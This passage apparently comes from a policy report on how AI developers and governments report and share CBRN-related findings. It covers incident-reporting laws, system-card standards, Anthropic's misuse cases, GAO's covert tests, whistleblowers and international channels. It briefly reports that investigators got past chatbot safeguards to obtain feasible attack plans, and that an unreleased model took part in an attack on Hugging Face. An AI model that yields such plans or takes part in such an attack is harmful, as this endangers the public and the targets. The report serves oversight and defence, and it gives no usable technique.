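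Such reports can lead to stronger safety regulation, as they did in the nuclear industry. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began research that led to new fire safety rules in 1980. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, it stationed inspectors permanently at every plant.

These comparisons support reporting before harm occurs, but the task is harder for AI. A reactor's containment either works or does not, and engineers agree on how to check. But experts can disagree about whether a model's help with a virus was meaningful, and a small change in the wording of a question may change the answer. The regulators in these fields also had years of experience with the technology and clear authority over it, and no American agency has both for frontier AI.

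### Would such a duty work?

Some of the Frontier Model Forum's warnings about reporting systems apply to Ortega's proposal. Its definition of an incident may be too broad. Developers and outside researchers find jailbreaks constantly, and almost any jailbreak could weaken a claim that a model's safeguards work. Ortega does not specify how strong the evidence must be for an event to count as an incident. Without a standard, a cautious company might report hundreds of trivial jailbreaks while a less cautious one might report none.

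Developers could also reduce their duties by making fewer or vaguer claims. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and require certain basic claims. That would probably work, but it would give the agency influence over releases, which the industry and the current administration would resist.

The reporting requirement could also discourage voluntary sharing, as the Forum fears. If a Forum member warned a rival about a jailbreak that worked on the rival's model, the warning would weaken the rival's national security case, and the rival would have to notify the government within 24 hours. A partial remedy would be to allow more time when the recipient fixes the flaw promptly and finds no sign that anyone has used it.

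The Forum's warning about short deadlines is less damaging. The Forum fears that officials will expect a full explanation before anyone has one, but Ortega asks only for a brief first notice. The European code also starts with an early report, followed by updates and a final report after the developer has resolved the incident. Arnold and Llerena would also accept a simple notice at first if writing a longer one would distract staff from containing the harm. For a suspected biological attack, even 24 hours may be too long. For a worrying test result with no sign of misuse, a week or two would give specialists time to check whether the model's answer was right.

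The most serious problem is capacity. Ortega's agency would need people who could judge a biological finding, investigate a company's model and coordinate an emergency response. CAISI has some ability to judge biological findings, but it is small. California's emergency office has experience with disasters but not with testing frontier models.

These objections justify narrowing Ortega's definition, but not waiting until people die to require a report. A law could require immediate notice of stolen model weights and of any sign that someone is using a model to prepare a CBRN attack. It could allow more time to report test results showing that a model gives substantial new help with CBRN weapons. Only a few companies train frontier models, so these reports should be rare enough for a small team of specialists to read every one.

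The details should go to federal officials with the right clearances, while the state receives a brief notice that an incident occurred. Ortega's proposal applies only to released models, so it would have missed the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It would also have to cover models before their public release. Ortega acknowledges that developers could write national security cases for internal use too, and the events of July 2026 are a strong reason to require this.

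## What the public and outside researchers are told

Developers' incident reports to state officials are confidential, so the public learns about the weapons risks of AI mostly from what companies choose to publish. Their main publication is the system card, or model report, which comes out with a new model and describes how the developer tested it. The section on CBRN weapons is hard to write because readers can't judge a test without knowing something about its questions and the model's answers, and those details are often dangerous to publish.

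### What to publish and what to hold back

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 *Issue Brief* on reporting biology tests sorts the details of a test into three tiers by who should receive them. The public gets the research question, the type of test, the participants' level of expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, which include government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, also get the detailed methods and a full account of the attack the testers had in mind. Specific weaknesses in a model go only to people who need to act on them, such as the developer and national security officials. The developer may share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

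Some experts argue that a developer should publish more about its tests when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability than when it has found one. This makes sense for security, because details of what a model failed to do give an attacker little help. But the public would then learn less about the models that are more dangerous.

The Forum's advice on naming models is less convincing. It warns against drawing "undue attention" to models that readily produce harmful information and have poor safeguards. Silence about such a model may keep attackers away from it, but it also shields the developer from criticism, and the Forum's members are developers. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum recommends naming a model that is already on the market so that outside security experts can help. Naming the model is the better rule once its developer has had time to fix it, since attackers can test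 a public model themselves.

Five months later, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a system card can earn full, half or no credit on each.

| Detail of a test | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
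|---|---|---|
| Scores | Publish in full for public benchmarks and in outline for private ones | Publish with the number of questions and runs and the margin of error |
| Sample question | Publish one without the hazardous parts | Publish one without the hazardous parts, and state whether it is typical |
| The feared attack | Give the full description only to trusted networks | Publish the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and how AI could help |
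| Techniques for drawing out the model's full ability | Give details only to trusted networks | Publish, or have an independent body confirm |
| Meaning of the scores | Publish the overall level of risk | Publish which scores would indicate a danger or rule it out |
| Ways past a safeguard | Tell only those who need to act, at least until the developer fixes the flaw | Outside its scope |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion on meaning with a hypothetical developer. Before testing its model, the developer registers that a score below 60 percent, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model cannot solve laboratory problems like an expert. A higher score would call for more tests. Registering the threshold in advance keeps the developer from moving it after seeing the result.

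STREAM's most useful idea is that a developer can leave details that are too dangerous to publish out of its system card without losing credit, if it shows them to an independent body, such as UK AISI, and includes that body's statement about them in the card. Under the Forum's approach, trusted researchers may see the same details, but nobody has to publish the researchers' opinion of them.

STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests, so a badly designed test can earn full credit if the developer describes it honestly. Its first version also leaves out red-teaming and experiments with human participants, which often provide the most important evidence.

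Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one card, and the other seven were met by none. No company gave a sample question, fully described how it drew out the model's abilities, or stated what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

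Small omissions can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. But OpenAI had used an easier version, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators used their recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI stated which version it used, and the creators published their recommendation only later, so this was not concealment. A sentence explaining that the easier format might hide progress would have helped readers without helping an attacker.

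### One system card from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has about 210 pages, about 16 of them on chemical and biological tests. The two products are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1. It also judged, with "some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June, Anthropic had said the same judgment was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

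The card contains most of what the Forum would publish in outline, including the field, the kinds of test and the overall verdict. It also meets an important STREAM criterion, because Anthropic states whether it tested the version with full safeguards or the more permissive one.

A reader can check some of the reasoning. In one automated test of RNA sequence design, the model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Human participants could spend two to three hours. A million tokens cost about $50, far less than a specialist earns in two to three hours, so a critic can fairly ask whether the model would have done better with a larger budget.

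The most important evidence is harder to check. The verdict on CB-2 depends largely on the opinions of a few human experts, and readers have to trust those opinions because they cannot examine all the work the experts judged. Confirmation from outside the company would help. The card includes a section on external testing for the risk that the model acts autonomously, and METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's. It has no such section for chemical and biological risks, and no section at all on radiological or nuclear weapons.

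Anthropic also publishes longer risk reports, and the card links to a redacted one from August. California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers need the description because they can't otherwise tell whether a redaction covers a virus name or a trade secret.

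### The accounts Anthropic blocked

System cards cover what a model could do in tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) also describes what some users had tried to do. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Two involved changing viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous, one involved the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two involved venoms and toxins.

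In the first case, a classifier blocked a request in May for help with a grant application. The application looked civilian, but the research was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform hid its users' locations, and its developer later built a way to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator regained access within days.

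Anthropic was frank about the limits of its safeguards. In the third case, its Opus 5 model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, and the classifier did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The classifier also did little to hinder the research on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed it mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It said the people involved were working scientists whom it was not accusing of meaning harm, and that identifying them could put them in danger. It also said it was withholding the specific biological agents, yet it named one virus and discussed features that might make it attractive as a weapon. This created a small risk of drawing attention to the virus as a weapon, and readers could have understood the case without those details.

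Anthropic was vaguer about what it told governments. It said it had shared findings from the first case with affected AI companies and government authorities, but did not name the authorities. For the other four, it described bans and improvements to its safeguards, and said only generally that it shares intelligence "where appropriate". If Anthropic published the number of cases it referred to officials, the public could see whether it passes such warnings on, and attackers would learn little of use.

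The missing context made it easy to overstate the danger. McPhillips wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity" in 30 days. Anthropic had linked all 35 to institutions of adversarial states, but described most of the efforts as ordinary civilian science.

The National (2026) reported one social media user's complaint that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". The complaint is fair for the biological cases. For some hacking and fraud cases, Anthropic published internet domains and other technical traces that companies can compare with their own records. It published nothing similar for the biological cases, where such traces might have identified the scientists. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusions, which support its own practice of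 offering advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. An independent body could have read the case files and checked that the public summary was accurate.

### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It released the results on November 18 in *Artificial Intelligence*. The tests covered explosives and attacks on the power grid, so they are not direct evidence about CBRN weapons.

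According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to an explosives scenario and two to a power grid scenario. All four produced plans with specific targets, times and methods, each in less than 12 hours. The platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

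The information in the plans was not new, but GAO concluded that the models had combined it within hours, rather than the weeks or months it might otherwise have taken. That comparison is less certain than the finding that the safeguards failed, because GAO's summary mentions no control group working without AI. GAO also tested only one scenario per platform, so the results cannot show how often each platform's safeguards fail. Developers generally reserve their strictest filters for CBRN weapons, and those filters may be harder to bypass. The result is still worrying for nuclear and chemical weapons, where a model can also be dangerous by combining scattered public facts.

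GAO named the four companies' products but presented the results as Platforms A to D, so the public cannot tell which product produced which plan. Its summary also leaves out the wording that defeated the safeguards. This was a good compromise because it held every company accountable for a failure without showing attackers which chatbot to use for which attack. Customers lost little useful information, since one test per platform would have been a poor basis for ranking the products.

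Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety, Bot Mutiny reported. That promise is too vague to check. In Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan warned that bad actors could misuse AI, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

### Who can check what the public cannot see

**Outside evaluators** can examine confidential evidence and publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. Their value depends on the terms of access. METR and Redwood Research were able to publish important findings on the Hugging Face break-in even though their investigation was limited, and readers knew what it had left out. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism, so the access agreement should let it publish its overall verdict without the developer's approval. The developer should be able to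 remove only hazardous details and real trade secrets.

Outside checks matter more because many companies have weak internal ones. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies they studied at zero on involving internal auditors in their safety frameworks. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

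**Legislators** can see evidence that even an outside evaluator cannot. Members of Congress may receive classified information because of their office, without the background investigation their staff must pass. They can question officials in closed hearings, change agencies' budgets and ask GAO to investigate. But they depend on agencies to tell them what exists, and a developer's private test results do not reach them automatically.

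Legislators who see classified material cannot tell voters what they have read. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, but he could not explain why. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of telephone records. A closed hearing on a biological finding could also leave the public uninformed, though the reasons for secrecy might be better.

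**Whistleblowers** may be the only source of accurate information if a company misleads both its evaluators and the government. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but not a contractor or an engineer on another team who happens to see a hidden test result.

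The employee must also choose the right recipient. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, if the employee reasonably believes that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators. California's older whistleblower law covers employees generally, but mainly for reporting violations of law. Hiding a worrying test result from the public may be legal.

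Information about CBRN weapons may be classified or Restricted Data, and a state law cannot authorize anyone to give either to an official without clearance. An employee who learned of a danger through a classified test would need to report it to a federal official who could lawfully hear it, and might need a lawyer with a clearance to find out which official that was.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

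On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated its rules on sensitive information. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

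The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers passed on and what the rules allowed. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone can break a reasonable rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. A developer needs such rules because a hacker might obtain a working biological jailbreak if an employee sent it to METR through an ordinary messaging app. But a company that decides case by case what its staff may tell an evaluator also controls the evidence the evaluator will use to judge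 it.

The developer and the evaluator could reduce this conflict by agreeing beforehand on what staff may discuss freely and which secure channel they must use for the rest. Someone outside the company's management should settle disagreements. Employees who followed these rules would need protection from dismissal, even if what they disclosed embarrassed the company. SB 53 does not clearly protect them, because an evaluator such as METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company.

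### Secrecy and embarrassment

Critics suspect that companies and officials cite security to hide their failures, and companies have hidden damaging data before. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, exposing many patients to heart risks, and that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests. An AI developer with a bad biological test result can claim, as Merck and Volkswagen could not, that publishing its data would help terrorists, and sometimes that will be true.

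The evidence against AI developers and the government is mostly circumstantial. CAISI stopped publishing some of its reports, and the White House kept its testing framework secret, but neither fact proves a motive. The case for withholding some details is very strong. Nobody outside a small group needs a model's dangerous answers, the exact prompts that produced them, or a list of the most promising chemical or biological agents, and a company that publishes these by mistake cannot take them back.

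Much of what developers leave out is far less dangerous. Reed and colleagues found no card in which the developer stated what evidence would overturn its conclusions, and that information would rarely help anyone make a weapon. It would also rarely help to know how many experts reviewed a result, whether any of them disagreed, how long a repair took, or whether an outside body saw the evidence. Security concerns do not explain most of these gaps. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write system cards on tight commercial schedules, which may explain some of the gaps, but embarrassment and fear of lawsuits are also plausible reasons.

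When a developer says that material must stay secret, outsiders can test the claim by asking it to show the material to an independent specialist who has the necessary clearance and is allowed to publish a short verdict. A developer whose material is really hazardous loses little by agreeing. If a developer refuses without proposing another reviewer, the public has good reason to be suspicious.

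## Sharing between countries

The independent specialist who checks a developer's secret evidence may work for another country's government. UK AISI has tested American companies' models before release, including for whether they could help someone carry out a biological attack. Other governments also have good reason to want these findings, because people abroad can use American models over the internet and a contagious disease would spread across borders. But each government that receives a finding could leak it or use it to help its own companies and weapons scientists.

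### What the institutes exchange

CAISI and UK AISI have the closest relationship. Their governments agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together, and later that year the two institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology as well as hacking. The developers gave both institutes access, so neither had to pass on a company's secrets without its consent.

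The two also belong to a wider network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were nine countries and the European Union. They committed to share research findings, results of domestic tests, ways of interpreting those tests, and technical tools, but, Thurnherr notes, only "as appropriate". In December 2025 the members renamed the network from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

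The new name describes the work fairly well, since members run the same tests on the same models and compare their methods. This is useful because a small change in a question's wording or language can change a model's score. Their early joint exercises mostly covered topics such as how models behave in different languages and whether AI agents leak private data, not CBRN weapons. The 2024 commitment does not oblige any member to hand over an unreleased model, a set of dangerous test questions, or intelligence about people seeking weapons.

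Some nuclear information cannot go to the whole network. The United States and Britain exchange weapon design secrets under a 1958 agreement, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them from helping countries without nuclear weapons to build them. A British expert with the right clearance might therefore learn from American officials whether a model's answer about a warhead was correct, while a Japanese expert could not. Hersman sees "profound knowledge gaps" separating the United States and Britain from most other countries, and expects the gaps to widen because foreigners have limited access to frontier models.

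Hersman thinks a joint international version of the proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would be too complex and slow to negotiate. Links between national bodies are more realistic, starting with one between CAISI and UK AISI. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the United States and Britain as the "Five Eyes", could join later if the partners can solve their export control problems.

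### Thurnherr's three tiers

In March 2025 Thurnherr proposed a way for the UK and US institutes to decide what information to share with the rest of the network. The first step is to ask whether sharing it would be useful. Sharing can align countries' standards, which spares companies conflicting demands and leaves them less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. It can also build trust and save small institutes from repeating one another's work.

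If the information would be useful, the institute asks whether it might contain a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is clearly no, the institute should share the information. If the answer to either is clearly yes, it should not share the information with the network for now. If it is uncertain, it should decide case by case.

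| Tier | Information | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Preliminary research, forecasts of capabilities and risks, detailed test methods, test results once the model is on the market | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Unreleased models and their test results, reports of cyberattacks on developers, model weights and other trade secrets | Withhold from the network for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

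The risk of losing companies' trust explains much of the third tier. If an institute passed a company's test results to ten governments before release, the company might stop cooperating, and the institute might not know enough to ask for what it was missing. Leaks could also help rival states catch up with American and British developers. A detailed report of a cyberattack on a developer is also sensitive because thieves could learn from it how to steal a model's weights.

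The recommendation for test results changes once the model is released, because the company's product is no longer secret. But the institute must still decide how much detail to give, as full results could embarrass the developer or point attackers toward a dangerous ability. Forecasts carry a similar risk, since an estimate that the next model will be useful for a certain kind of misuse might encourage someone to steal it.

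Thurnherr also mentions drawbacks that the framework does not account for. Preparing information takes staff time, and an institute that has shared its strategy may find it harder to change it. If every institute adopts the same methods, they may all miss the same danger. This last drawback is serious for biology, where two teams are more likely to notice that a model can help with a step one of them overlooked if they use different tests.

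The tiers are a sensible starting point, but they sort information by type rather than subject. A test result about invented facts and one about nerve agents both fall in the gray area if the model is already on sale. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories need finer divisions because results on some topics are much more sensitive than others. For CBRN weapons, even the first tier needs care, because testing software is no longer harmless to share once it contains questions and model answers about pathogens.

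Waiting for release also means that most countries would learn of a danger only when people there could already use the model. Suppose UK AISI found that an unreleased model could help novices grow a dangerous virus. Under the proposal, most of the network would hear nothing until the model was on the market. With the developer's consent, UK AISI could instead tell the other institutes that a model with a serious biological capability was coming and roughly when, without describing what it could do. Companies might well accept this, because such a warning would reveal few trade secrets.

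### The dispute over British testing

Thurnherr warned that the UK and US institutes might lose their privileged access to information. About 18 months later, the UK institute seemed to be losing that access.

In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials had signaled "zero chance" of a British exemption. Britain regained access at the end of the month, but its officials had seen how quickly they could lose it.

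In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only certain American organizations could use the model, which Anthropic had designed for cybersecurity and life sciences. Biologists had to apply through a program the company had developed with the US government.

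The model was therefore directly relevant to biological weapons. British testers could presumably use Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, but testing it would mostly show whether the safeguards worked. The decision caused fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

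On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. On September 22, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

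One reason a senior US official gave was that American systems should be secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The other was that "they're American companies" and US policy was to review every new frontier model first. It is unclear how consistently the government had applied that policy. OpenAI had let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, although American officials may have finished their own review by then.

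The first reason is fairly convincing for hacking, where a few weeks' head start gives officials time to repair software. It is weak for biology, where a few weeks achieve little and British specialists might notice a danger that American testers had missed. Keeping unreleased models from Britain would remove one place from which they could be stolen, but it would leave a larger weakness in place. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that the companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

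Neither the companies nor the British government openly criticized the request. Anthropic had said when it released Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible". OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. According to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, admitted that the institute had not received the model but said it had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". Britain depended on the companies' goodwill and had little to gain from a public quarrel.

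The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House had reversed its request within about three weeks. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately, and that UK AISI would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that representatives of President Trump and of the two American companies named in the original request did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. The reversal allows developers to share their models but does not require them to.

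OpenAI and the AI Security Institute have continued to work together. On December 1, the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests of OpenAI models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The tests did not cover CBRN weapons, and the institute did not say whether it had received GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. Common standards alone would not prevent another dispute like this one. A written agreement between the two governments could do more if it let the United States review a model first but limited the delay to, say, two weeks, with an exception for urgent biological or chemical findings. The companies would still have to agree to take part.

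### How the OPCW protects chemical secrets

Countries that trust each other much less than Britain and the United States do already share information about chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose 193 members include the United States, Russia and China. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations, so the organization holds military and commercial secrets from rival states.

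An annex to the convention and a more detailed OPCW policy set the rules for these secrets. Information is classified as OPCW Restricted, OPCW Protected or OPCW Highly Protected, depending on how much harm disclosure would do. The state that supplies information can choose its level. The OPCW's director-general can also classify information if its release might damage a member or the convention's work.

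OPCW employees may read only what they need for their jobs, and their secrecy agreements last until five years after they leave. The OPCW must give a member state at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to read confidential information about activities in that state. Where possible, staff store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the factory it came from. If a member and the organization disagree about a breach, they can take the dispute to a special commission.

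The OPCW used this system after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018. It published a summary confirming Britain's identification of the nerve agent, but gave the chemical's name and structure only in a classified report for member states. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, could also read the full report as a member state.

These rules do not remove the danger of spying or the suspicion that secrecy creates. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network. In 2019, internal documents leaked from the OPCW's investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and critics used them to accuse the organization of suppressing dissent. An OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, but this did not settle the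 dispute over the evidence. An AI body would need a way for its experts to record disagreement without leaking documents.

### How the IAEA counts nuclear incidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run its Incident and Trafficking Database since 1995. About 145 states take part voluntarily. Each names an official contact, who tells the agency when nuclear or other radioactive material is lost, stolen, found unexpectedly or offered for sale. Reports include failed attempts to steal or smuggle material. When agency staff read about a possible incident in the press, they can ask the state concerned to confirm it.

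The official contacts and some international organizations, such as Interpol, can see details of individual cases. The public gets totals in a short fact sheet. From 1993 to the end of 2023, states reported 4,243 confirmed incidents, of which 350 involved confirmed or likely trafficking or malicious use. Many of the others were ordinary losses, thefts or cases of improper disposal.

This split works well because it lets the public see roughly how large the problem is without revealing to smugglers which border post missed a shipment. But the totals are easy to misread. A country with good radiation detectors and honest officials will report more incidents than one that never looks, and an increase may only mean that reporting has improved. Likewise, an AI developer with good monitoring would find more suspicious users than a careless one.

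### What would work for AI

A system for sharing AI security information could copy several parts of these arrangements. The company or government that supplies a finding could decide how widely others may share it, as states do at the OPCW. National contacts could exchange restricted details and publish only totals, as they do through the IAEA. Reports could include near-misses, which the American state laws on AI incidents mostly leave out.

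If an American developer found a jailbreak that made several companies' models help with a nerve agent, CAISI could tell every national contact that the problem exists, what kind of weapon it concerns and how urgent it is. Only countries with an affected developer would receive the jailbreak itself, and nobody would need the models' answers. The public would see only a yearly total of incidents, which would include this one.

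The main difficulty is that companies hold most of the facts about AI models. Private companies also run most of the chemical factories that the OPCW inspects, but the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass laws that make those companies report to their governments. No treaty requires governments to collect CBRN findings from AI developers. Without national reporting laws, an international database would contain only what companies had chosen to tell their own governments.

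If all warnings went through governments, a government could also block one, as the White House briefly blocked British access to models. Developers could avoid this by sending urgent warnings directly to affected companies abroad, with a copy to both governments. But laws on exports and nuclear secrets can make that illegal, so governments would have to approve the arrangement beforehand.

AI findings are also harder to contain and check. A jailbreak remains usable after its discoverer is arrested, unlike smuggled uranium, which police can seize. A developer may also replace its model several times in a year, while a chemical factory keeps most of the same equipment between inspections. An AI body would therefore need to send warnings within days and review old entries often.

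Anonymous totals would protect companies less well than they protect states. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a report of one stolen model in Britain would almost identify the victim. A worldwide total published once a year would hide more, though journalists might still guess which company was involved. That risk would be tolerable for most incidents, since the aim is to keep dangerous details from attackers, not to spare companies all embarrassment.

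### Channels with China

A workable channel with China would be valuable because Chinese developers also build powerful models and often publish the weights, which they cannot recall. China is not a member of the network of AI institutes, and its companies are not members of the Frontier Model Forum.

Publicly known official contacts from 2023 to 2025 dealt mostly with general principles. China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which expressed concern about AI risks in biotechnology. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to US technology restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement did not cover AI models that might help someone build such weapons.

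None of these steps created a known channel for sharing CBRN findings. Intelligence services or diplomats may have exchanged warnings privately, but outsiders cannot tell.

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. China's official AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, also lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. The Chinese and US governments therefore share at least one fear, since a terrorist with a contagious virus would threaten both countries.

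A full exchange would still be risky despite that common interest. If the United States or China described in detail what its models can do with pathogens, the account could help the other country's military scientists. Each side might also suspect that a warning was meant to slow its companies down. A safer channel would carry only a few kinds of message, such as notice that someone has stolen a dangerous model, that a terrorist group is using a particular company's service, or that a newly released model has a serious safeguard flaw. The recipient could act on any of these without learning how to make a weapon.

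The existing chemical and nuclear agencies could help the two countries agree on what such messages should contain, because officials from both countries already work under the agencies' confidentiality rules. But neither agency covers biology, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The two governments would have to build a biological channel almost from nothing, even though biology is where they most need fast warnings.

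## Deciding what is shared with whom

Even with a narrow channel between the United States and China, someone would have to decide what each message contained and who could read it. AI companies face the same decision whenever a tester finds a jailbreak or a reviewer notices a dangerous user. Computer security has three established procedures for making this decision, and a 2024 proposal adapts one of them to dangerous AI capabilities.

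### Handling labels

The simplest procedure is to put a colored label on the message. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a standard from an international association of computer security teams, has four:

- **Red:** only the individuals who receive the message, such as the people at a meeting
- **Amber:** people who need to know within the recipient's organization and among its clients (a stricter version leaves out the clients)
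- **Green:** the recipient's wider community, but not through public channels
- **Clear:** anyone.

The sender chooses the label and can add further restrictions. Only the sender can permit a recipient to share the message more widely. The labels have no expiry date. They are not a legal classification, and FIRST does not intend them to affect freedom of information laws, so a red label would not by itself protect a document from a public records request.

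The protocol would need some changes to suit information about CBRN weapons. FIRST's reasons for choosing red or amber concern the privacy, reputation and operations of the organizations involved. A developer that followed them could mark an embarrassing failure red and choose a looser label for a dangerous transcript that embarrassed nobody. Unless the sender of a green message defines the community that may see it, recipients should assume it means everyone in cybersecurity, which is far too many people for a biological jailbreak. Red can be too strict, because a manager who receives a red message is not allowed to show it to the engineer who could repair the filter.

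Labels are still worth using because they take almost no effort and fit in the subject line of an email. But they mainly control what recipients do with a message, and the sender must first decide who should receive it.

### Disclosure with an embargo

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and waits to publish while the maker fixes it. Security researchers call this agreed delay an embargo. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45. The deadline pressures slow companies, because the finder may publish even if the fix is not ready.

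An embargo is harder to manage when many organizations need to prepare. In 2026, the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. After a two-month response, OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan for such cases, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*:

1. The software's maintainers and outside researchers confirm the flaw and build a repair, using frontier models to look for ways around it.
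2. Affected organizations, such as web hosting companies, get a head start.
3. Government agencies join the response.
4. Once the repair and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
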